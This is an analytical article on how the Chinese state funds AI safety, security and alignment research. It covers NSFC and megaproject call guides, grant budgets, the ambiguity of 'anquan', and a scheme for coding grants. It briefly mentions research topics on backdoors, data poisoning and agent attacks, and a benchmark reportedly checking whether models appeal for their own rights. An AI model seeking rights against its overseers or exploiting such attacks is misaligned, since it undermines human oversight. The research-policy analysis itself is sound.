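# Chinese state funding for AI safety, security and alignment research

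## How public research money is awarded in China

The Chinese state funds research on the safety, security and alignment of artificial intelligence (AI) through the same channels as the rest of the country's science. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Alignment research aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Robustness research aims to keep a model working correctly under unusual, noisy or hostile inputs, while content security keeps a model's output within the state's legal and political limits. No ministry publishes a total for this funding, so any total has to be compiled from calls for proposals, laboratory accounts, procurement notices and the funding lines in scientific papers. These sources record different stages of a grant.

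### Who pays

The civilian funders disclose very different amounts about their spending, and the military discloses least.

- The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main funder of basic research grants. It also runs themed programs, including one for explainable and general-purpose AI methods with its own guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), and joint funds with companies.
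- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the National Key Research and Development Program, a family of topic programs for applied research, and the national megaprojects, which concentrate on a few fields that the leadership has singled out. AI is one of them.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs its own institutes and gives them "stable support", money that an institute receives without competing for each project. A 2021 opinion of the State Council, China's cabinet, puts the academy's Strategic Priority Research Program in this class. The text is in Beijing Forestry University's *国家重点研发计划上位管理制度汇编* (2026), a compilation of research funding rules.
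- National laboratories work on priorities that the party leadership sets, and state key laboratories sit inside universities, institutes and companies. Both can receive operating money as well as project grants, so calls for proposals capture only part of what the state spends on them.
- Cities have their own funds. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会, 2026) offers a fixed 2 million yuan for a single project in one basic research call (a US dollar buys roughly seven yuan). The Beijing Natural Science Foundation (北京市自然科学基金) lists small joint-fund projects at 300,000 yuan over two years. Local governments also back "new-type R&D institutions", which the 2021 opinion wants them to fund steadily and leave free to spend on anything that a list of prohibitions does not rule out.
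- The National Social Science Fund supports the social sciences and humanities, which is where much work on AI law and ethics belongs. It has fund rules separate from the NSFC's, as the contents of a second compilation show, Beijing Forestry University's *“十四五”以来国家及主管部门科研经费管理政策文件制度汇编* (2025).
- The armed forces pay for research through their own channels. Civilian programs can serve them too: the overall goal of the AI megaproject includes wider use of AI in national defense, according to its current call guide, the megaproject office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026).

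### Who has run the programs since 2023

In a 2014 reform plan, the State Council (国务院, 2014) complained that central science programs duplicated one another and that applicants sought money from several at once. It ordered the creation of a single national platform to manage the programs. The reorganization of March 2023 moved strategic decisions to the party and much of the science ministry's program work to other bodies.

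The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body, now sits at the top of China's research system. It determines the state's strategic research tasks and major projects, coordinates the layout of national laboratories, and coordinates military with civilian research, according to the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The science ministry serves as the commission's executive office. According to the State Council's English-language account, State Councilor Xiao Jie justified the change to legislators by citing international competition and "external containment and suppression". Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, rank the new commission and the reshaped ministry as the most important elements of the reform.

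The science ministry transferred planning for high-tech industry to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and four project-management centers to other agencies, as People's Daily (人民日报) reported in *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). The center for rural technology went to the agriculture ministry, the one for biotechnology went to the health commission, and the other two, including the High Technology Research and Development Center, went to the NSFC. The science ministry kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories and the megaprojects, and it still supervises the NSFC.

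Rules from March 2024 divide the work of running the National Key Research and Development Program. The science ministry collects ideas for new topic programs, sets the overall layout and carries out the final acceptance of each program. A lead body (主责单位), often another ministry, is responsible for a topic program's results. If the lead body is a ministry, it delegates the daily work to a professional agency (专业机构), which receives applications, organizes expert review and monitors the projects. Beijing Forestry University lists eleven lead bodies that have their own implementing rules, including the industry ministry, the NSFC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

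The NSFC awards its own basic research grants and also manages programs whose goals the state has set. The NSFC (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026) issued this year's call for the brain science megaproject as lead body, and its High Technology Research and Development Center (国家自然科学基金委员会高技术研究发展中心, 2026) describes itself as a professional agency for national programs. A notice with the NSFC's name on it may therefore concern money from outside its own grant budget.

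The AI megaproject has a separate office, which compiled the 2026 guide. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), a notice to the university's faculty, lists that office as the sponsor. The guide mentions a lead body but does not identify it.

### What plans and leaders have said

Chinese leaders have begun to speak about AI *anquan* more often and somewhat more specifically. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based group that follows the field, notes that the official English version used "safety" where some earlier documents had "security". On April 25, 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According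 to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Xi Jinping spoke there of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the readout called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Xi also promised tax incentives, procurement and financing, but in the part of the speech about developing AI. Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 appeal for a global governance framework, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects with similar remarks, concerned diplomacy. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of 2025 promotes the use of AI across the economy. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) cites it as the basis for a project call with two themes, industrial applications and AI for science, neither of which is about safety. The notice from the High Technology Research and Development Center presents the 15th Five-Year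 Plan, for 2026 to 2030, as the framework for the current round of state science programs. None of these texts appears to contain a budget line for AI *anquan* research, which is unsurprising because the National Key Research and Development Program funds a priority only after a lead body has written a program around it and the finance ministry has approved the cost.

### One grant, from call guide to paper

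The National Key Research and Development Program is a useful example because its detailed rules are public. Funding figures first appear in the implementation plan for a topic program, which includes a cost estimate for the topic program's full duration. The science and finance ministries review the plan, and the finance ministry approves the central government's share of the funding. The 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish the plan.

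The lead body's yearly call guide (指南), which lists the available topics and the terms of application, is usually the first information outsiders see. Lead bodies differ in what they must disclose in it. The natural resources ministry must state the number of projects, the maximum central funding, the qualifications applicants need and any requirement for funding from other sources, and in principle it must allow at least 50 days before the deadline. Under the program's general fund rules, a guide may give the estimated cost of the batch but does not have to. The natural resources ministry does not publish its guides for classified projects. The absence of a public call on a topic is therefore weak evidence that nobody funds it, especially if the topic involves national security.

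Applicants file through the national management platform. In an April 2026 call for international projects, the science ministry (科技部, 2026) asked the lead institution to sign an agreement with every partner, and the institutions and project leaders to sign integrity pledges. Institutions must normally have been registered on the mainland for a year, and project leaders should be no older than 60. A scientist may in principle lead or apply for only two projects at a time across the large national programs. For the AI megaproject, according to NYU Shanghai, a leader must also work on the project for at least six months a year, and one project may have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. Foreign scientists can lead a project if a mainland institution employs them. The program's rules do not provide for publishing applications, so an unsuccessful proposal on AI safety leaves hardly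 any public trace.

The professional agency then runs the review. At the natural resources ministry, a first round cuts the proposals to three times the number of planned awards, and the remaining applicants defend theirs before a panel. The ministry checks that the proposed winners fit the guide. For unclassified projects, the agency then posts the list of proposed winners for public comment, and it discloses the reviewers' names after the review. This list is the earliest public sign that a particular team will get money. The ministry's rules require the notice but don't require it to state the amount of each award.

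After a project is approved, the agency and the lead institution sign a task agreement (任务书) that sets out the project's targets, the tests for judging whether the team has met them, and the amount for each participating institution. This would be the best document for an outsider trying to classify a grant as alignment, robustness or something else, but the rules do not require anyone to publish it. The fund rules require an institution to disclose the project's staff, spending, large equipment and results, but only within the institution. The first payment should arrive within 30 days of signing, after which the lead institution reports to the agency once a year.

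When the work ends, an accounting firm audits the spending and uploads its report to an official system, though institutions with a strong record can submit their own accounts instead. Within six months, the lead body and its agency give a verdict of pass or fail, which the lead body sends to the institution. Figures for each project's actual spending therefore exist, but they stay with the institution and its supervisors.

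Grants are often easiest to trace through scientific papers. Every output must carry the words "National Key R&D Program of China" and the project number. Under the natural resources ministry's rules, the final evaluation is based on outputs that list the project first. Authors with several grants therefore have a reason to list the program first, whatever share of the work it paid for. The required wording does not include the amount of funding.

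### What a published sum means

Chinese funding guides distinguish the state appropriation (国拨经费), the central government's share of a project's budget, from matching funds (配套经费), which applicants must find elsewhere. The AI megaproject office's 2026 guide requires at least four yuan of matching funds for each yuan of state appropriation on every topic, but does not give the amount of the appropriation. A team receiving 10 million yuan from the central government would therefore need at least 40 million yuan in matching funds, and a press report calling this a "50 million yuan state project" would overstate the central contribution fivefold.

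Matching funds can include public money. Under the fund rules of the National Key Research and Development Program, they can come from local governments, the institution itself or other outside sources. They must be cash and cannot come from other central funds, and each provider must commit in writing. If the megaproject uses the same definition, a city grant could also be counted as matching funds for a national project, and adding the two budgets together would count that money twice.

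NSFC guides often quote only direct costs, so their figures can understate the full value of a grant. Direct costs cover equipment, operating expenses such as materials and travel, and pay for students and hired staff. Indirect costs cover buildings, utilities, administration and performance pay for researchers. The State Council's 2021 opinion caps indirect costs at 30 percent of the first 5 million yuan of direct costs, excluding equipment, 25 percent of the next 5 million and 20 percent of anything above that. For pure theory, such as mathematics, the limit is 60 percent. The guide for one corporate joint fund, the NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026), gives average direct costs of about 2.6 million yuan for a four-year "key support" project. With no equipment in the budget, the 30 percent cap would allow up to 780,000 yuan more, for a total near 3.4 million, part of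 which comes from the company.

The difference between planned and actual spending is the hardest to correct for. A funding guide gives the planned number of projects and the approximate amount for each, but lead bodies can fund fewer projects than they announce. In a "horse race" (赛马制), a format described in the forestry administration's rules, several teams start on the same problem and the funder adjusts their number at each checkpoint, so some teams may not receive money to the end. Some projects get their subsidy only after they deliver.

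Even a full award can go partly unspent. Unused money carries over from year to year while a project runs. The science ministry used to deduct a point in the final evaluation for each percentage point by which spending fell short of 95 percent of the central budget. It dropped that rule in November 2021. Now a team has to explain itself only when spending falls below half, counting bills still due and expected costs, and it loses points only if the experts find the explanation wanting. A team that passes leaves the remainder with its institution, which must use it for research but can use it on another subject. (The compilation prints the fund rules under a 2025 document number, though the text itself bears a 2021 date, so some details may have changed since.)

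The 2021 opinion also promotes a lump-sum system (包干制) for talent grants and basic research. Under this system, the project leader decides how to spend the money without drawing up a budget, so a basic research grant that covers both AI safety and ordinary model development may have no planned split between the two.

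## What "anquan" covers and how to classify a grant

An outsider who doesn't have the task agreement usually has to classify a grant from the wording of the call. The word *anquan* alone is little help, because Chinese agencies use it for false statements by models, data poisoning attacks, politically forbidden text and equipment that detects contraband.

### Why one word serves for both

English-speaking engineers generally use "safety" for harm that a system causes through faults, design mistakes or foreseeable misuse, and "security" for protection against attackers and other threats. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering, traces the two ideas through technical standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Security work starts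 from assets, attackers and weak points. Zhao also borrows a shorter test from Bloomfield and Rushby: in a safety problem the system harms its environment, and in a security problem the environment harms the system.

Chinese computing has long translated both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, and laws and national standards have entrenched this usage. Engineers use compounds to distinguish them. *Gongneng anquan* (功能安全), functional safety, covers dangerous equipment failures, while *xinxi anquan* (信息安全), information security, covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These compounds aren't always translated literally. For example, three Chinese vehicle standards have "information security" in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. Chinese also lacks an established general term for security that includes threats such as model theft and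 supply-chain attacks but excludes accidents. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new name marked a turn toward national security and criminal misuse, but the usual Chinese translation is the same for both names.

Zhao wants researchers to call security *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from diplomacy and guard work, and to keep *anquan* for safety. He would not change the official names of laws and standards, so existing call guides will be no clearer even if researchers adopt his proposal.

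Social order is clearly part of what Chinese regulators mean by *anquan*, but a coder should not read it into a research call that gives no other sign of it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear near "safety" in European and American documents, and near *anquan* in Chinese ones, more often than chance would predict. "Health" ranked first in the European texts, "robustness" in the American and "stability" in the Chinese. Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* is in practice synonymous with keeping social order, but their counts support a weaker claim. They cut the texts into overlapping windows of about 15 words. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, and 128 of these also contain *anquan*. But *anquan* appears in 2,294 windows, so about 94 percent of them don't mention stability.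 The second-ranked word, "evaluation", also scores nearly as high as "stability".

### Words that narrow the meaning

*Kekong* (可控, "controllable") is the qualifier most likely to mislead someone searching for research on loss of control. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 call guide for the AI megaproject, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*, includes a task for an "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) computing unit that runs on Chinese chips and operating systems. Control here means independence from foreign suppliers. The ministry's 2022 guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, lists controllability among five properties of algorithms for legal researchers to study. An NSFC call from November 2024 includes a "reliable and controllable" framework for AI governance and *anquan* among its aims. The last two uses concern how AI systems behave, but neither specifies who should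 control what.

*Kexin* (可信, "trustworthy") has at least three technical uses in the same two megaproject guides. In the 2022 guide, it relates to explainability. The ministry expected better explanations to make foundation models (large general-purpose models) more trustworthy, and it set a target of a 20 percent gain in trustworthiness for models with added knowledge. In the 2021 guide, one use relates to hardware security. The ministry wanted chips with "secure and trusted execution", listed alongside the isolation of users who share a chip. The other relates to record-keeping, in a task on "trustworthy" sharing of public health data through blockchain.

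*Neirong anquan* (内容安全), content security, usually narrows the subject. A similar phrase, "the *anquan* of generated content" (生成内容安全性), is looser. In its call for basic research on generative AI (*“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*), which took applications in January 2024, the NSFC used this phrase without specifying whether the concern was abuse, false statements or political speech.

*Wangluo anquan* (网络安全), cybersecurity, suggests protection against attackers, but bodies with the term in their names have wider remits. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote a voluntary AI risk framework that covers bias, biological weapons and loss of human control, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Program titles can be just as uninformative. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*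 (2022) announces a program on "cyberspace security governance", which could mean protecting AI models or using AI to protect networks.

Officials also string the qualifiers together, which does not narrow their meaning. When regulators issued a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a national guide to AI risks, an official at the national computer emergency center spoke of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

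### Translations that change the meaning

Translators and commentators render *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both. Chinese leaders often pair the word with development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* gives the pair as "development and safety" in its account of a speech by a senior party leader, whereas Arcesati, commenting on translated policy texts in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers), writes of "security and development". CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* uses "safety" for the government's chatbot requirements, while IAPS describes one of them as a test of "safety/security". These differences usually matter little, but in two cases they change what a reader would think an organization had promised or was for.

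The first is a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Its Chinese name, 人工智能安全承诺, contains *anquan* once, while the English version refers to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in the pledge a strong similarity between Chinese and foreign views on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this, because ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to a government standard whose list of 31 "main *anquan* risks" starts with violations of "core socialist values". English readers see two commitments, one about accidents and one about attacks, but the *anquan* in the Chinese title could cover both and political censorship as well. The standard is good evidence of what regulators require from these firms, but weaker evidence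 of what the firms meant by the pledge, since a company can test for both political content and catastrophic misuse.

The second case is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's "self-described counterpart" to foreign AI safety institutes. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by Stanford's DigiChina project just before the launch, translates its Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and turns a network into an association. Someone who knows only the English name would expect a membership body devoted mainly to safety, and might count its whole budget as safety money. The Chinese name suggests a research network with two aims, listed in the usual official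 order. DigiChina thinks that *anquan* clearly means safety here, but adds that Chinese policy thinkers have a longer tradition of work on "AI security" in a different sense. It also found an older website with the same Chinese name and another English one.

A coder should therefore start from the Chinese text and leave *anquan* untranslated until something else in the text settles its meaning.

### Five kinds of failure

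Zhao's two-way test is too coarse for sorting grants. A model that deceives its operators and a model that misreads an X-ray both harm their environment, but preventing these failures requires different research. A chatbot that discusses a banned subject also harms its environment if the state decides what counts as harm. Sorting projects by the failure they try to prevent gives five categories.

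1. The system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, or escapes their control. Alignment research belongs here. Chinese experts have given the problem more attention recently: Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the governance framework released that September.
2. The system makes mistakes, or nobody can explain what it does. This covers false statements, biased decisions, unreliable behavior on unusual or noisy inputs, and explainability. A search for *anquan* will miss some of this work. CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* is a translation of an NSFC guide that names poor robustness and poor explainability among the problems to solve, yet does not mention safety in its scientific objectives.
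3. Someone attacks the system or its data. Examples are poisoned training data, stolen models, leaked personal records and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model.
4. The system's output breaks the state's content rules. Content security and political value alignment both go here, even when the researchers use the same training methods as in category 1.
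5. Someone uses AI as a tool for policing or cyber defense. This is not AI safety research, since the project addresses dangers that come from elsewhere. The draft of the National Key Research and Development Program's *“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑”重点专项2022年度公开项目申报指南*, written to support a "Safe China" campaign, has a whole section on *shehui anquan* (社会安全), public security. The section opens with a device for detecting contraband by its light spectrum. Some of these projects may not involve AI at all.

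Robustness falls on both sides of a line. Research on hostile inputs belongs in category 3 and the rest in category 2.

One accident can involve several failures. In an example from Zhao, an attacker gets past the signature check on a self-driving car's software update and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The car might then crash, which is a safety failure. A project to strengthen the signature check would still go in category 3, because it addresses the attack. A project to make the car stop when its perception becomes unreliable would go in category 2, even if the same crash prompted it.

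Mixed projects need a main category and, where appropriate, a secondary one. The main category should follow the results the team must deliver, which many call guides list as assessment targets (考核指标), because applicants can easily mention fashionable dangers but have to meet the targets. The full award counts once, under its main category. Anyone who wants an upper limit for spending on attacks, for example, can also count the awards with category 3 as their secondary category. Dividing the money by the number of phrases devoted to each aim would give false precision, because there is no reason to think that a team spends in proportion to the phrasing.

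Some projects have no leading aim. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests models for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality". IAPS reports that one of the academy's benchmarks apparently also checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own. These tests span categories 1, 2 and 4, so the work is best coded as "mixed" unless the academy publishes what it spends on each test.

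Texts too vague to code should go into a separate group, outside the subtotals. In 2022, for example, the science ministry invited young scientists to break through bottlenecks in making AI generalize, cooperate, evolve and be "safe and trustworthy". Applicants could pick any part of the task, so a team could win this money without doing any safety research. If a later project title or paper shows what the team did, the coder can move the award to the matching category. Dividing the vague money among the categories in proportion to the clear cases would assume that the two groups are alike, and nobody knows whether they are.

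### Four call texts, coded

Three of these texts are tasks from AI megaproject guides, and the fourth is an item in the NSFC's generative AI call. The last column gives each text a code that another careful reader could defend.

| Call text | Main category | Secondary | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 task on data security and privacy | 3 | None | Ordinary machine learning, with 3 as secondary |
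| 2022 task on legislation for trustworthy AI | 2 | None | Too vague to code |
| 2026 task on scientific hallucination | 2 | 3 | Mixed, 2 and 3 |
| NSFC item on values and safety alignment | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The 2021 task is the easiest to classify. The ministry wanted methods that let many devices train a model together without exposing personal data, using encryption and differential privacy (adding noise so that no individual's record can be recovered). It also wanted ways to detect and resist network attacks, adversarial examples and poisoned data. The targets include good resistance to attack and a working system of attack and defense on a scale of one million devices. All this fits category 3. A stricter coder might argue that joint training is mainly a way to use data that its owners will not share, so most of the task helps people build AI and only the part on attacks protects it. The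 targets also include efficient computing and communication, which partly supports this reading. The stricter coder would take the entire award out of category 3, which would change the total.

In the 2022 task, the ministry asked legal researchers to study whether existing law works for AI, how to govern data and algorithms, and how to assess the risks of AI products. The word *anquan* does not appear in the task, so a keyword search would miss it. Category 2 is the best fit because the ministry asked for a system of algorithm audits and a method for identifying product risks, both ways to catch faulty or opaque systems. But it also asked for proposals to promote the AI industry, a development plan for law as an academic discipline and a searchable database of foreign rules. A coder who gives weight to these would call the task too vague. The mention of "controllability" is not enough to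 put the task in category 1, because the term appears in one clause with transparency, fairness, inclusiveness and accountability and has no target of its own.

A keyword search could misclassify the 2026 task because its title refers to tools for "mechanism alignment" (机理对齐), using the same Chinese word for alignment that researchers use for human values. Here it means agreement with scientific laws, so the tools should detect when a model reverses cause and effect or proposes an impossible experiment. Category 2 is the main code because most of the targets in the megaproject office's 2026 guide concern errors. Teams must detect at least 90 percent of fake citations, trace the sources of data with at least 85 percent accuracy and cut the average rate of hallucination, meaning false or invented output, by at least 15 percent. Category 3 comes second because the office also names poisoned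 external tools, contaminated data and *anquan* vulnerabilities. This coding is uncertain because teams must also detect and repair at least ten types of "new *anquan* risks", which the office does not list. If most of the ten are attacks, "mixed" would be the better code.

The coding of alignment money depends most on the NSFC item. The NSFC wanted alignment methods that match human value preferences, generalize well, withstand adversarial pressure and make large models more harmless and more effective. This is alignment in the ordinary sense, so category 1 is primary, with category 3 secondary for the adversarial part. There is a case for category 4 because the NSFC complains about the *anquan* of generated content in the call's introduction, and Chinese regulators rank political values first among content risks. A researcher could satisfy the item by training a model to refuse political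 questions. But the NSFC wrote "human values" and did not mention socialist values or content rules, so reading them in requires an assumption about the funder. The item has no assessment targets that would settle the question. It also does not mention deception or loss of control, and a coder who reserved category 1 for those dangers would place none of the four texts there.

Two coders should classify the texts separately and publish both sets of codes. An average would hide their disagreements, and there are so few funding calls on alignment that a single disagreement can change the count of relevant texts from one to zero.

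### Is the distinction foreign?

A Chinese official could object that the split between safety and security comes from English, and that a scheme built around it will find gaps in Chinese funding that are only artifacts of translation. Guo and Zhang lend this objection some support. They argue that Europe, the United States and China govern different things under the same vocabulary, and that Chinese policy fuses technical safety with national security. On that view, a project that keeps chatbots politically reliable is AI safety as its funder understands the term, and an analyst who excludes it from the total is judging China by someone else's definition.

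The failures differ whatever anyone calls them. A model can invent a citation without being attacked, and encrypting its training data will not prevent that. It can also obey every content rule and still pursue a goal that its users never set. Chinese institutions already act on some of these differences. China has separate families of national standards for functional safety and information security, and the megaproject's managers put privacy attacks and scientific errors into separate tasks. Zhao answers the related complaint that safety and security are too entangled to separate by comparing them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which are also entangled but which doctors still need to tell apart. He writes in Chinese for Chinese engineers, though many of the standards he relies on are international.

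The objection is harder to dismiss for category 4, content control. Whether a biased or political answer counts as a failure depends on whose norms apply, which is not purely an engineering question. Leaving content control out of "AI safety" is therefore a judgment about which norms should count. An estimate of Chinese funding should list category 4 separately so that readers who disagree can add it back. Category 5 is different because its research uses AI against some other danger and does not study the AI's own failures.

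## National Natural Science Foundation calls for AI safety research

Five NSFC call guides, with deadlines between January 2024 and March 2026, list 65 research directions, six of which deal with safety or security. Two of those six mention aligning a model's values. Three of the guides belong to a multi-year program on explainable and general-purpose AI methods. The other two announced special projects, a small one on generative AI and a much larger one on data science and AI.

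| Guide | Applications | Grants planned | Yuan per grant | Years | Safety directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, 2024 | April 2024 | about 25 | up to 800,000 | 3 | 1 of 11 |
| | | about 6 | about 3 million | 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Explainable AI, 2025 | March 2025 | about 15 | about 400,000 | 3 | 0 of 5 |
| | | about 6 | about 3 million | 4 | 0 of 9 |
| | | about 3 | 8 to 12 million | 4 | 0 of 3 |
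| Explainable AI, 2026 | March 2026 | about 5 | about 2 million | 3 | 0 of 7 |
| | | about 4 | 3 to 5 million | 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Generative AI | January 2024 | 6 | 500,000 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Data science and AI | December 2024 | 10 to 15 | 2 to 3 million | 2 | 3 of 12 |

In the explainable AI guides these sums are direct costs. The generative AI guide does not specify what the 500,000 yuan covers.

### The explainable AI program

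The NSFC opens all three of this program's guides with the complaints mentioned earlier about the poor robustness and explainability of deep learning, the dominant way of building AI. The NSFC also considers deep learning too dependent on data. It wants theory that explains why deep learning works, new methods that combine learning with explicit rules, and applications of AI in the sciences. CSET's translation of the 2025 guide lists supporting China's "dominant" position in international scientific competition among the program's purposes.

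*Anquan* had its own direction only in 2024, the first of the three years. The NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* lists it seventh among 11 topics for "cultivation projects", the program's small exploratory grants. The NSFC wanted methods for training models jointly and making predictions without exposing private data. It also wanted ways to analyze, mount and resist attacks that use adversarial examples, poisoned data or backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and to repair the damage. Another item covers how a machine learning framework, the software developers use to build models, could disrupt, damage or control a model. The last item covers methods for rating the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models.

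Most of this is security research (category 3 in the earlier scheme), and the ratings fit category 2, errors and opacity. None of it is alignment research, as "control" here means control that an attacker might gain. If the NSFC spread its 25 or so cultivation grants evenly over the 11 topics, two or three would go to this one, worth less than 2 million yuan in total. The whole 2024 round had a planned budget of up to 38 million yuan.

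The individual research directions don't support counting much more of the program as safety research, even though explainability is in its name and falls in category 2. A more generous count would raise the 2024 safety funding to as much as 38 million yuan. The NSFC asked, for example, why a model's error sometimes jumps during training, how performance changes with scale, and why models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. Alignment researchers could use the answers, especially to the last question, but the NSFC linked the work on training to faster algorithms and gave no safety purpose for the rest. Only a few directions have robustness itself as a goal, including a 2024 topic on the mathematical theory of error, robustness and stability in neural networks.

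The NSFC's 2025 guide, posted on January 24 of that year, no longer included the *anquan* direction. The closest remaining items were a topic that includes detecting inputs unlike the training data, and a larger project that would use formal logic to make AI reasoning more reliable. In 2024, a team with an unlisted idea could apply under an open topic for related methods. The next two guides had no such topic, and applicants had to state which listed direction they fit, so a team working on data poisoning had no obvious place to apply.

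The most likely reason for the change is that, as the program matured, the NSFC shifted from small exploratory grants to large projects with numerical targets. In 2025 it cut the cultivation topics from 11 to five, dropping quantum machine learning and graph networks as separate topics along with *anquan*, and in 2026 it offered no cultivation grants. A shortage of money cannot explain the 2025 cut, since planned spending rose that year to between 48 and 60 million yuan. Alternatively, the NSFC may have regarded the subject as covered by its November 2024 data science and AI project, although a different department ran that project.

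The closest thing to safety research in the NSFC's 2026 guide is a project on world models, which predict how a physical scene will develop. The team must study how to estimate uncertainty, plan within risk limits and make safe decisions. The model's simulations may break key physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy, at most 5 percent of the time. A prototype that links the world model to a robot or similar agent must succeed in at least 85 percent of attempts at three kinds of task, such as handling objects. The project's main aim is a capable model, but it includes useful robustness research. Funding would be 3 to 5 million yuan over three years.

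Applications of AI to science, medicine and engineering make up a growing share of the program's research directions. They accounted for four of 19 in 2024, seven of 17 in 2025 and seven of 11 in 2026. These counts include only directions where such an application is the main result, which excludes three in 2024 that mixed scientific applications with general methods. The 2026 list includes fusion reactor design, imaging at extreme scales, a pathology model for use in hospitals, and aircraft and space engines, for which the team must build at least three prototypes. The guides do not divide the budget by topic, so the shares of funding may differ.

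### The generative AI call of January 2024

The first of the two special projects was small. The NSFC planned six grants of 500,000 yuan each, or 3 million yuan in total, to run from March 1, 2024 to the end of February 2025. Researchers could apply from January 18 until the afternoon of January 22.

The NSFC describes the call as having six layers: theory, architecture, computing efficiency, safety alignment, evaluation and applications. Each layer has one research direction. The alignment direction is the NSFC item on human values that was coded earlier as category 1, though category 4, content control, would also be defensible. Besides harmlessness, the NSFC wanted the alignment methods to train stably, work reliably in applications and improve a model's reasoning, so it did not treat lower performance as an acceptable trade-off for safety.

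The evaluation direction covers automatic grading of model outputs. The listed dimensions include harmlessness, factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, instruction following and long-document handling. A grant here might produce a safety test or mainly a general quality benchmark. "Mixed" is the best code, because accuracy belongs in category 2 while harmlessness could mean category 1 or 4. Of the remaining directions, only the last covers science, which it lists with finance, education and medicine as fields for specialized models.

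The call had six grants and six directions, so the NSFC may have intended one grant for each, though the guide does not promise that. If so, the alignment grant was worth about 70,000 US dollars. That could pay for students and experiments on an existing model, but hardly for training a large one. In 2024 Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, cited Concordia AI's view that the state had made no major investment in safety research, then asked whether a new grant program for "generative AI safety and evaluation" meant a change of course. The program's description and timing match this call. If they are the same, the label makes the call sound more specialized than it was, since four of the six directions are about understanding generative AI, making it cheaper or putting it to use.

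### The data science and AI call of November 2024

Ten months later, the NSFC's information science department offered nearly 12 times as much, with 35 million yuan in direct costs for a special project that took applications from December 1 to 10, 2024. The NSFC listed incomplete governance and *anquan* rules among the weaknesses of Chinese AI and devoted one of the project's three strands to the subject. The other two cover training data and new generative techniques. None of the 12 research directions is mainly about applying AI to science, although some call for tests on scientific data or in fields such as medicine.

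The first topic in the governance strand is the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence. The NSFC wanted researchers to study the security and privacy risks that arise when a single agent perceives and plans, and when several agents work together. It also wanted them to develop ways to measure those risks, including attacks that carry over from one model to another, and a framework for testing agents throughout their operation. Category 3 fits best as the main code because the NSFC refers to complex "attack and defense" scenarios, and category 2 is secondary because the topic includes work on trustworthy evaluation. The text does not mention that an agent might pursue goals of its own.

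The second direction, a theory of models' "intrinsic *anquan* and controllability", has the title that most suggests work on loss of control. Part of it resembles what alignment researchers call interpretability, since the NSFC wanted teams to reverse-engineer neurons and show visually why models are vulnerable. Another large part is about copyright. Teams were to develop watermarks and fingerprints that let owners prove that someone has copied their model, even without access to its inner workings. The direction also covers detecting and correcting abnormal behavior when people use a large model, but the call doesn't make clear whether this means the user's behavior or the model's. "Mixed, 2 and 3" is a fair code. Some of the results could help people keep a model under control, but the NSFC did not make that a separate goal.

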